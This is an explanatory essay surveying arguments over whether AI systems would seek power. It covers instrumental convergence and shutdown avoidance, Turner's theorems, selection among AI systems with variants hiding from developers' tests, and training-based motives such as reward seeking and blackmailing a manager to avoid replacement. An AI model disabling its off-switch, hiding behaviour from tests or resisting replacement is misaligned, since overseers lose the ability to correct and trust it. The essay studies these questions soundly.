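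LeCun's remaining claim was that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, and he cited the lack of dominance behaviour in orangutans as evidence. Orangutans are a poor example because, as the previous section showed, the males do compete for dominance. An instrumental goal cannot be worth more to an agent than the final goal it serves. For the robot with one delivery to make, preventing shutdown is worth only 0.05, half as much as the built-in penalty. But even a weak instrumental goal can determine what an agent does if it outweighs the agent's reasons not to pursue it, and those reasons may be very weak if the designers left a gap in the safeguards.

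Partway through the dispute, Bengio summarised it as a question of whether people could solve the problem of misalignment. He thought it reasonable to believe they would, but he was not sure. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not, because failure could threaten humanity's existence.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

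Russell's example concerns a single robot with a known objective, but instrumental convergence is a claim about many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the view that fears of power-seeking AI come from imagining AI as human. They answer that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment, whatever the agent is like.

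In one of their examples, an agent starts in a small maze where it can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, which is a single state it can't leave. It also can't leave either room once it has entered. The right room has two places where the agent can stay for good. The left room has one, though the agent can also move back and forth between that place and another.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and stands for a goal. The formula is:

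POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R(s) is the reward for being there. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. V\* is the total reward the agent would collect if it acted perfectly from s onward, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

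If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. In the right-hand room, the agent can choose the better of two places to stay, so each of those places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. The place to stay in the left-hand room has a power between 1/2 and 2/3.

Turner and colleagues then ask what is optimal for "most" reward functions. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to different states. For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does best to avoid it. With a thousand states and a thousand different rewards, avoiding shutdown is best in 99.9 percent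 of the assignments.

One of their results holds for every discount rate. If one action leaves an agent with all the options that another would, or exact copies of them, and the agent can't reach those options any other way, then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. Few real environments are so symmetrical. Another result applies more widely, but only to agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to end up where there are more lasting outcomes to choose from, which usually means avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. If the rules stay the same but the scoring changes at random, avoiding the ghosts is still best in the long run under most scoring systems.

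The results aren't true by definition, because gaining more power isn't always the best way to get reward. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time when rewards are random.

The proofs assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment it can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are rarely fully observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that agents that value the future almost as much as the present would gather resources at others' expense. They also point out that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so the rewards an actual system learns from are not chosen at random.

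### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

Gallow and the philosopher David Thorstad both object to Bostrom's inference that an agent would pursue something because it would be useful. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. An AI could also find that the downsides of seeking power outweigh the benefits. Some people have told Gallow that the downsides would be much smaller for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about what the superintelligence wants.

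Gallow tests the argument without such assumptions by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia and picking her desires at random from all possible desires. He assumes she is rational and asks what she would probably choose. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. Her desires can concern anything about how the world turns out, including what she does. If she most wants to calculate pi, for example, she might not want to interrupt the calculation to turn humanity into computer parts.

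When Sia has more options or has to make several decisions in a row, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. In an example with three acts, she chooses the one that leaves least to chance about 38 percent of the time and the one that leaves most to chance about 29 percent of the time. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what she would choose afterwards. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth, but at best weakly supports Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

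This result applies to minds with random desires, which nobody is trying to build. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any other desire, but he sets the point aside. Training an AI for a task can make it safer, because it's unlikely to end up with a bizarre goal. But it also makes the AI more like Russell's robot, which has an ordinary goal and a good reason to stop people from switching it off.

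Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing that AI systems would pursue power is not enough to predict a catastrophe. They would have to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. In terms of the coffee example, his scruples are safeguard terms that are large and broad enough. He denies that anyone has shown that AI systems would lack similar scruples.

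Thorstad has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to predict a catastrophe. One is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without disempowering humanity. An agent that seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only putting itself in a better position to reach its goals, which might include saving the whales.

Another objection is a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep in endless variations but never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most reward functions would make it optimal to go there. The danger would then have an easy solution. It seems more plausible that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as much the same as being switched off,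 which would make counting states a poor way to predict what agents do. This weakens the link between the theorems and real systems, because people have to decide what counts as a separate state.

Thorstad's final objection is that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave by reassigning its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more dangerous either. His upbringing and capacity to learn make some values far more likely than others. Similarly, how likely an AI is to resist shutdown depends on its training, which Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include.

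This is a good objection to the theorems, but its strength depends on how reliably training produces the intended values. Thorstad's examples show how training can fail. Researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad argues that these were simple systems, and that more capable ones learn from much broader experience. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, a scenario of Russell's, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

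That answer shows that the model understood what people would object to, but not what a system would do during a long task, when nobody had asked it a moral question and an unusual shortcut was available. Thorstad is right that no known failure of this kind comes close to a disposition to disempower humanity. But a system's values wouldn't need to be nearly so distorted for it to cause smaller problems, such as getting around a restriction to finish a job.

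### A partial defence

Tarsney replied in 2025 to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. He agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but offers results that support part of the claim. His model drops Turner and colleagues' assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time. The agent instead cares about final outcomes and tries to get the best result on average.

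He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If that position also lets the agent do a little better whatever its goals are, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept a small risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to providing this improvement. Survival usually does too, on the simplifying assumption that a surviving agent can always do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

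These results fit Gallow's finding that agents favour acts that leave them with more choices later. But the results apply directly to few real decisions, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose a travel company offers a customer two ways of choosing between three destinations. Under the first, she rules out one and a coin toss decides between the other two. Under the second, she has a 60 percent chance of going to her favourite and a 20 percent chance of going to each of the others. If she would enjoy two of the destinations and hate the third, she should choose the first, which guarantees a good holiday. If she would enjoy only one, she should choose the second. So the company has to know something about her tastes to predict her choice.

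Tarsney uses two options of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose without further information about their goals. The exception is when an agent could gain nearly complete control over what happens. An agent with almost any goal would find such control attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much in trying to get it. In a world like ours, where no individual can hope for such control and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may predict little.

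An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. A conflict arises when agents want different things and none will give way. Even then, Tarsney leaves open how often a power-seeking agent would need to disempower others.

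Tarsney also mentions that an AI might have an aversion to seeking power, which could stop it even when power would be useful. LeCun would say that designers should build in such an aversion, and Tarsney does not argue that they would fail. His results concern agents with unknown goals, and he does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts of promotion can support the argument's dangerous version. A supporter might say that something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This is easy to work out in the coffee example, because the goal is a single event with a known probability. It is harder to say what would count as promoting a goal such as being a good assistant.

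### Which AI systems the argument applies to

Gallow and Thorstad both conclude that nobody can predict dangerous power-seeking without assumptions about the agent's goals and how it came to have them. Varying the coffee example helps show which assumptions matter. The argument that an AI would seek power is most convincing when the AI has open-ended goals, plans far ahead and understands its own situation.

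A goal is open-ended if an agent could always do more to achieve it. In Gallow's example, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would only delay her. She might still stop someone from switching her off on the way, if this took less time than it was likely to save. An agent with a limited task can therefore have a reason to avoid interruption, but it usually has little reason to gain more power than the task requires. With an open-ended goal, more resources can keep being useful, and the potential gains may grow until they outweigh a fixed penalty, as they did when the coffee robot had three deliveries to make. In the extreme case, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", an agent could value achieving some goal so highly that this outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

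Long-term planning matters because gaining power usually requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Suppose the coffee robot has one delivery to make and no safeguard term, but values the coffee 10 percent less for every minute until it arrives. If the delivery takes 16 minutes, the coffee is worth about 0.185 when the robot sets out. Removing the 0.05 chance of shutdown is then worth about 0.009, less than the 0.01 the robot would immediately lose by disabling the switch. The robot leaves the switch alone because it gives too little weight to a delivery 16 minutes away.

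To act against its operators, the robot would also have to know that they might stop it, how they would do it, and how it could prevent them. If it doesn't know that anyone could switch it off, it expects a value of 1 from just delivering the coffee and 0.99 from disabling the switch first, so it has no reason to disable the switch. A chess program may plan many moves ahead, but it has no information about the computer it runs on or the fact that someone could turn it off.

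LeCun argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their tasks without referring back to it, so they could not depart from what they had learned. This was a fair objection to applying Russell's example directly to the AI of the time. By 2025, Tarsney could describe language agents. In these systems, a user gives a language model an objective in ordinary words, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Such an agent may still have modest goals and good values, but it chooses its actions to reach an objective.

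None of these features requires a desire for rank, and people have practical reasons to want all of them. A company that put an AI in charge of a warehouse for a year would want it to keep improving deliveries, order stock months ahead, and know which staff could interrupt its work.

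## Whether competition would select for power-seeking AI

A company with an AI in charge of its warehouse would eventually compare it with other systems and keep whichever got the best results. Its competitors would buy or imitate that system. LeCun and Zador's argument relies on AI never having gone through natural selection, but these choices may amount to a kind of natural selection. AI systems could then come to seek power even if nobody designed them to and none of them worked out that power would be useful.

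The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, soon after Darwin published his theory of evolution, that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Hendrycks (2023) developed the idea more rigorously in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI systems that deceive people, gain power and have weak moral constraints.

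### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population that has:

- variation, meaning that its members differ from one another
- inheritance, meaning that later members resemble the earlier ones they come from
- differences in reproduction, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others because of their traits

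These conditions do not require genes or living things. Hendrycks applies them to web browsers, which differ in their features and mostly build on earlier versions. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it grew slow and unreliable, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser based on the same technology as its rival, Google Chrome.

AI systems seem to meet the conditions too. Developers build different models, and customers adapt them to different tasks. New models inherit much from old ones, because developers modify earlier versions or, when they train a model from scratch, reuse designs and data that worked. People also run more copies of systems that do well. Hendrycks's main critics, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, accept all this but disagree with him about which traits selection would favour.

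### Why selection might favour selfish systems

A *selection pressure* is whatever makes some variants of a system more likely than others to be kept, copied or imitated. Hendrycks argues that competition creates a selection pressure for selfish AI, by which he means AI that behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense.

Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only not to get caught. The competitor's AI may obey the law nearly all the time. But when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice, it has an option that the law-abiding AI lacks, so on average it will make more money, and other companies will then want an AI like it.

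Hendrycks makes a similar argument about which AIs survive. A company is more likely to keep an AI that is so built into its daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance than one that is easy to switch off. He also expects supervision to decline, because after months in which nobody has had to correct an AI's decisions, a company can save money by no longer checking them.

Natural selection has also produced plenty of cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people. Animals often help others that can return the favour, but a very advanced AI might gain little from people's help. Animals also help relatives, who share their genes. An AI would have much more information in common with other AIs than with humans, so this mechanism could lead AIs to help one another but not people.

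The danger depends on how strong the selection is, as Hendrycks explains in lecture slides also called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Selection will be stronger if AI systems change quickly, if they come in many varieties, and if their owners compete intensely.

Hendrycks believes that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to deep learning, in which systems learn for themselves and often acquire abilities that nobody predicted. The change is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It makes selfishness in AI systems harder to detect, but it doesn't show that the systems have become more selfish.

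### Hinton's chatbots and chimpanzees

Geoffrey Hinton expects selection to act on AI systems that compete with one another directly. In one of his examples, the more self-interested of two chatbots takes more data centres, uses the extra computing power to learn more, and gets ahead of its rival. Nathan Gardels reports the same reasoning about superintelligent systems in his Noema Magazine article on Hinton's 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. Hinton expects evolution to cull these systems, and he expects the one that can grab the most resources to become the smartest.

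The chatbots in this example act in their own interest. Companies currently decide which systems run in their data centres, so such a chatbot would gain only if a company gave it more computing power or it obtained some without permission.

At a conference in New York in 2026, Hinton traced human loyalty to strong leaders and nastiness towards other tribes to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps. He thinks the race between companies to make the smartest AI will likewise "lead to things that aren't nice beings towards us" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

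Hinton's comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks. The chimpanzees that fought were the same animals that reproduced, so success in fighting could spread a readiness to fight. In the AI race, the companies compete and the AI systems are their products. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) argues that these products need not take on the traits of the competition between the companies. The comparison would fit better if AI systems did much of the competing themselves.

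The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to Hinton's talk of "beings" because he considers language models a kind of interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. But the argument about selection doesn't depend on whether language models are beings, since competition would select among them as it did among web browsers.

### Breeding by people

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions: they vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But humans decide which dogs breed, and they have usually killed or stopped breeding dogs that attacked people. As a result, many breeds are meek and obedient.

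By this standard, AI is still domesticated. People decide which models to build and release, and they generally want AI that is helpful and does what they ask. GPT-5 was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed with other models in the wild. Boudry mentions chatbots that encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave his spouse, and says that companies hurry to stamp out such behaviour.

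Domestication can produce dangerous animals, such as fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a military could select AI systems for lethality. In both cases, the people doing the selecting want the dangerous trait. Boudry argues that even rival states have no use for an AI that might turn on its makers.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection comes in degrees. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, in which each dimension is a way a process can resemble textbook natural selection, such as how faithfully parents pass on their traits or how smoothly small changes affect success. Bacteria and finches would be near the corner where the resemblance is strongest. Computer viruses are further away because, although the most infectious ones spread, most viruses do not mutate. So are empires, which grow and compete without having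 offspring in any clear sense.

AI development differs from textbook natural selection in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from one another, so a model has no clear line of descent. They also make large changes, while animals mostly evolve by small steps. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with foresight do the selecting. They think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

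Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in an appendix to his 2023 paper, where he answered that people have less choice than they seem to because they must select whatever keeps them competitive. If a developer refuses to build a selfish but effective AI, someone else may build it. Once people depend on a system, it may also be too late to select against it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet to redesign it for security. He concluded that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

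This answer shows that foresight alone is not enough, because a breeder who would go bankrupt breeding gentle dogs will not breed them. But it doesn't show that competition rewards selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that whether it does depends on what customers and regulators want. Air travel is competitive, yet it has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, despite predictions that competition between operators would erode safety.

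However, airline passengers have an unusually strong interest in safety because they are on the plane. A company that uses an AI to beat its competitors may not suffer if the AI harms somebody else. Customers can also only reward what they notice. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful, and that people may end up rewarding an AI for telling them what they want to hear.

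Boudry and Friederich concede two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators may struggle to foresee all the ways it could go wrong, and its developers do not fully understand how it works. They argue that neither difference makes selection blind. People bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some of those crops, including some potato varieties, turned out to be poisonous, but the breeders had not selected for poison.

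Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that there is grave danger in one case, where AIs copy themselves without supervision, much as domestic animals go feral when they escape and control their own breeding. If the copies varied and competed for computing power and money, natural selection could make them strive for dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry says that reading Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich is now less worried about them but still worries about other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

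They add that an AI free of human control might plan its own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind. The result could still be disastrous, since the AI would select for whatever it valued. They claim only that natural selection would not cause such a disaster.

Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that a trio of biologists and AI scholars later challenged his and Friederich's view in a paper on "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The journal then published a commentary by Boudry and a short reply.

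### A population of two types

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the companies that choose which AI systems to copy. It starts with a large population in which 99 percent of systems are ordinary and 1 percent are a variant that grabs resources whenever it can. In each round of copying, the variant spreads 5 percent faster than the ordinary type.

At the start, there is one resource-grabbing system for every 99 ordinary ones. This ratio grows by 5% per round, so the two types are equally common after about 94 rounds, when the ratio has grown roughly 99-fold (1.05^94 ≈ 98).

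Now suppose developers also remove 10 percent of the resource-grabbing systems in each round. The variant's growth relative to the ordinary type becomes 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945. Since this is less than 1, its share falls each round, and after 94 rounds it makes up only about 1 in 20,000 systems. Developers don't have to catch every resource-grabbing system, because removing more than about 4.8 percent of them per round outweighs a 5 percent advantage.

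This result supports Boudry and Friederich, but it assumes that every resource-grabbing system is equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that nine in ten such systems are obvious and the rest are hidden, perhaps because they grab resources only in situations that no test covers. Developers remove 10 percent of the obvious ones each round and none of the hidden ones.

| Round | Share with no removal | Share if developers remove 10% of all | Share if developers remove 10% of the obvious ones |
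|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 3.3% | 0.24% | 0.56% |
| 50 | 10.4% | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| 94 | 49.8% | 0.005% | 9.0% |
| 141 | 90.8% | 0.0003% | 49.5% |

Removal at first cuts the total share of resource-grabbing systems by almost half. But the hidden ones keep spreading and make up half the population after about 141 rounds, so removal has delayed that outcome by 47 rounds. Meanwhile, the developers wrongly conclude that removal is working, because the systems they can detect become rarer in every round. By round 50, the detectable systems have fallen from 0.9 percent of the population to about 0.05 percent, while the hidden ones have risen from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent.

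Hendrycks makes this argument without quantifying it. He compares AI to the Volkswagen cars whose software lowered their emissions during official tests and let them pollute more on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people often restrain themselves when they expect punishment.

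Boudry and Friederich object that the argument may be circular. An AI that hides its selfishness to pass a test must already be selfish, so selection does not explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair criticism of stories about a scheming AI. But a hidden variant in the example need not intend to deceive anyone, just as a snake that looks like a vine does not know it is disguised. The example only requires that a few systems differ in some way that the tests happen to miss.

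They also object that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and responding effectively, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. The example partly supports their objection, because it assumes that hidden systems stay hidden even after they become common, when they would presumably cause more trouble and more people would be looking for them. It also assumes that hiding doesn't slow a system's growth. If holding back while people were watching reduced a hidden system's growth by more than about 4.8 percent, that system would dwindle too.

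How far the variant spreads also depends on whether new designs inherit it. If developers replaced the whole population with a new design every 20 rounds, and the variant restarted at 1 percent each time, it would never exceed 2.6 percent. Hendrycks would answer that new designs reuse old data and training methods, so the variant may not fall back to 1 percent.

The length of a round is equally important. If each round is a new generation of models and takes a year, 94 rounds take 94 years, which gives developers plenty of time to improve their tests. If AI systems copy and modify themselves every day, 94 rounds take about three months. Hendrycks thinks generations could be even shorter. Boudry and Friederich answer that people should not let AI systems reproduce by themselves at all.

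### What selection would favour

The variant may grab resources because it wants to rank above other systems, because it has worked out that resources help with its task, or out of something like habit. The reason doesn't affect the calculation. Variants that behaved the same way would spread at the same rate, because selection acts on what systems do and only indirectly on what they want.

Competition can select for behaviour that gains resources without selecting for a dominance drive. A chatbot that users find charming may spread because they refuse to give it up. Hendrycks would call this selfish behaviour, but he says that selfishness in his sense does not require intent. One of his examples is the liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is more likely to eat it.

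Selfishness in this sense doesn't always involve seeking power either. Hendrycks notes that an agent may spread better by giving some of its resources to its offspring, or by sacrificing itself for its relatives. Elephants evolved to be smaller and less powerful in places without predators. Small, cheap AIs that never resisted shutdown could similarly outnumber powerful ones if they were what most customers wanted.

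Boudry and Friederich instead call an AI selfish to the extent that its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. They present Hendrycks as predicting "instinctive drives" for self-preservation and dominance, but much of his argument is about behaviour and doesn't depend on such drives. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "selfish" means. The charming chatbot is selfish by Hendrycks's definition, but Boudry and Friederich would probably compare it to a cocker spaniel, whose genes spread because people like floppy ears. They consider it misleading to describe that spread as manipulation.

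Whether the chatbot is harmless depends on how it affects the people who keep it, which neither definition settles. A pet's floppy ears don't harm its owner, but a system that spread by making its users dependent on it could do real harm without wanting anything. If enough of an economy relied on such systems, people might no longer be able to switch them off in practice.

Selection could in principle produce a true dominance drive, but only under fairly special conditions. High rank would have to help a system spread, and valuing rank for its own sake would have to work better than pursuing it only when useful. A built-in drive may help an animal that cannot work out what rank will bring, but an AI that can plan has less need of one, and the drive could make it start contests that weren't worth winning. Hendrycks describes a different extreme, a "fitness maximizer" that consciously values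 its own spread above everything else. Such a system would be extremely dangerous, but it would give up rank whenever doing so helped it spread.

Selection could also lead to power-seeking without instrumental convergence. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Even if he is right, a variant that grabs resources could still spread without any reasoning about goals. Conversely, Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their reply to Hendrycks does not address instrumental convergence. An obedient, carefully bred AI could still work out that locking the kitchen door would help it deliver the coffee.

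### Racing and caution

Even without selection among AI systems, competition can make AI more dangerous by making its developers less careful. A company that skips a month of tests to release a product before its rival may release a dangerous system, and a single such system may be enough to cause harm. Boudry, who rejects the argument that competition will breed selfish AI, accepts that developers in a race may be tempted to release dangerous and untested products.

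Carelessness can also strengthen selection for resource-grabbing systems. If the developers in the example had time to remove only 3 percent of these systems per round instead of 10 percent, the variant's relative growth would be 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185 per round. It would spread again, but take about 250 rounds to reach half the population.

Much of what Hinton said in New York in 2026 fits this argument better than the one about chimpanzees. He said that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", whereas someone interested in the future of humanity might try many approaches in the hope of developing better beings. He thinks people can still make AI that cares about them but that nobody is putting much effort into it, a complaint that does not depend on evolution.

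It is harder to establish how much racing has reduced caution. In TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, Hinton says he believes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would rather have the money. His belief is not evidence of what any company did.

OpenAI began as a non-profit that meant to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Boudry wrote in 2025 that it had since sidelined its non-profit arm and joined a cutthroat global race. This shows that competition can change a developer's purpose, although it doesn't show that OpenAI gave up any particular safety measure as a result.

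Governments can respond to competition in the same way, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate less. TechRadar reports that US President Donald Trump has presented AI as a contest that a country either wins or loses. He argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, and pushed for development to continue so that the United States could keep its lead over China. This matters for Boudry and Friederich's comparison with air travel and nuclear power, because regulation helped make those industries safer.

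TechRadar also notes that heads of AI companies are among those calling for an international slowdown. A company that wanted to be more careful but was afraid to lose ground would have good reason to ask for one, since it could then take more time without giving its rivals an advantage. But a company already ahead might ask for one to protect its lead.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is also inconclusive. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, which could have resulted from haste or an ordinary mistake. Attributing the incident to competition would require evidence that OpenAI knew of a safer design and rejected it to save time.

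Competition can also push towards caution. Boudry observes that some chatbots became so careful that customers complained they were boring, and that people ridiculed Google when its image generator produced ethnically diverse Vikings. The companies apparently feared offensive output more than dull output. But customers who notice an offensive picture at once may never learn that a developer skipped a test for behaviour that appears only when the system is not being monitored.

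## What training and observed behaviour show about AI motives

The arguments from evolution, instrumental reasoning and competition give reasons to expect certain motives in AI, but none of them depends on observing an AI system. Since 2025, researchers have tested some of these predictions on language models by threatening to replace the models, giving them goals that conflict with their employer's, and announcing a shutdown halfway through a task.

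"Motive" here means whatever best explains a system's choices across different situations, whether or not the system feels anything. Even this definition may assume too much. *Stated values, revealed habits*, an essay on measuring AI behaviour, warns that equating what a model tends to do with its values can mislead, and recommends thinking about habits instead. A man who locks his front door every night may be afraid of burglars or may do it without thinking. Watching him lock it again won't show which, but seeing whether he still locks it in a building with a guard might. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an investigation of misbehaving language models, found that careful changes to the prompt or the environment were by far the most effective way to test a suspected motive.

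### How training could produce motives

Developers begin training a large language model with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Many of these texts depict struggles for dominance, such as war memoirs, gossip about office politics, and novels in which brothers fight over a throne. Others are condolence letters or gardening advice. A model that predicts all of this well can continue almost any of it, so pretraining plausibly produces a model that can play many characters, with the situation determining which one appears. In an essay published by Human Progress, Boudry quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce text to match, just as it would in a romance novel.

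Developers then train the model towards one particular character. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude to follow a written "constitution" that describes how it should behave. This stage could produce helpfulness, honesty or a willingness to accept correction, and it is the nearest thing in present models to the built-in submission that LeCun wants. But it may not cover every situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of this training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. A model trained this way may learn to behave well in conversation without learning how to behave when it has tools.

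In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, something scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to a good score more likely. For example, code might earn a point if it passes a set of checks. Developers can use this method to teach good manners, but when they score only results, it could teach a model to plan, persist and get around obstacles, including ones that people put there on purpose. It could also teach the model to pursue the score itself instead of what the score is meant to measure.

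*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from Apollo Research, distinguishes two forms of reward seeking. A model with the terminal form tries to please whoever grades it and has no further purpose. A model with the instrumental form pleases the grader now so that it can do something else later. The instrumental form would be harder to correct, because training might teach the model more about its graders without changing its underlying goal. According to the list, current models probably have the terminal form, though there is likely a continuous range between the two.

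A finished model has usually been through all of this training, so a single act can have several explanations. Suppose a model blackmails a manager who is about to replace it. The explanations differ in what they predict when the circumstances change:

- A model with a dominance drive should seek a hold over people even when nobody threatens it and no task requires it.
- A model that reasons instrumentally should resist when shutdown would cost it a goal, and stop resisting once the goal is complete or another system will pursue it equally well.
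- A model that imitates should behave differently depending on how closely the situation resembles a familiar story, and on which stories it has learned.
- A model confused by its instructions should stop when somebody makes them clear.
- A model that pursues test scores should take an interest in how the scoring works, and break rules where that might help its score.

### Ruthless or malleable goals

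The researcher Steven Byrnes expects these motives to change as AI improves. His 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is a conversation with a fictional optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Byrnes predicts that, unless somebody invents new techniques to prevent it, ASI will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its purposes, and will not care whether people live or die. He agrees with the optimist that this is a "very specific and strange thing" to expect.

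Byrnes argues that an AI able to found a company and run it for years would need a way to find actions that work, since random actions would fail. He thinks only two ways are practical. In imitative learning, the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does the same. In what he calls consequentialism, the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. An imitator is not ruthless by default, because the people it imitates aren't. But a search for whatever works will exploit any gap in its objective, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

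Byrnes believes that present language models owe almost all their abilities to imitation. He therefore doesn't expect them to be ruthless, and says their good behaviour is no evidence about ASI either way. He worries that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people have already written. Humans invented language, science and industry without examples to copy, and Byrnes argues that an AI able to do the same would have to rely on consequentialism, whether it was a modified language model or something different.

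Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, took a more hopeful view in his blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He considers it crucial to ask what goal ChatGPT has. Its goal could be said to be to act friendly, helpful and inoffensive, or to predict the next word as accurately as possible, or both, or neither. Aaronson suggests that powerful AIs may also have partial goals, malleable goals, or goals that differ depending on how one looks at them. Such a system would not much resemble Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

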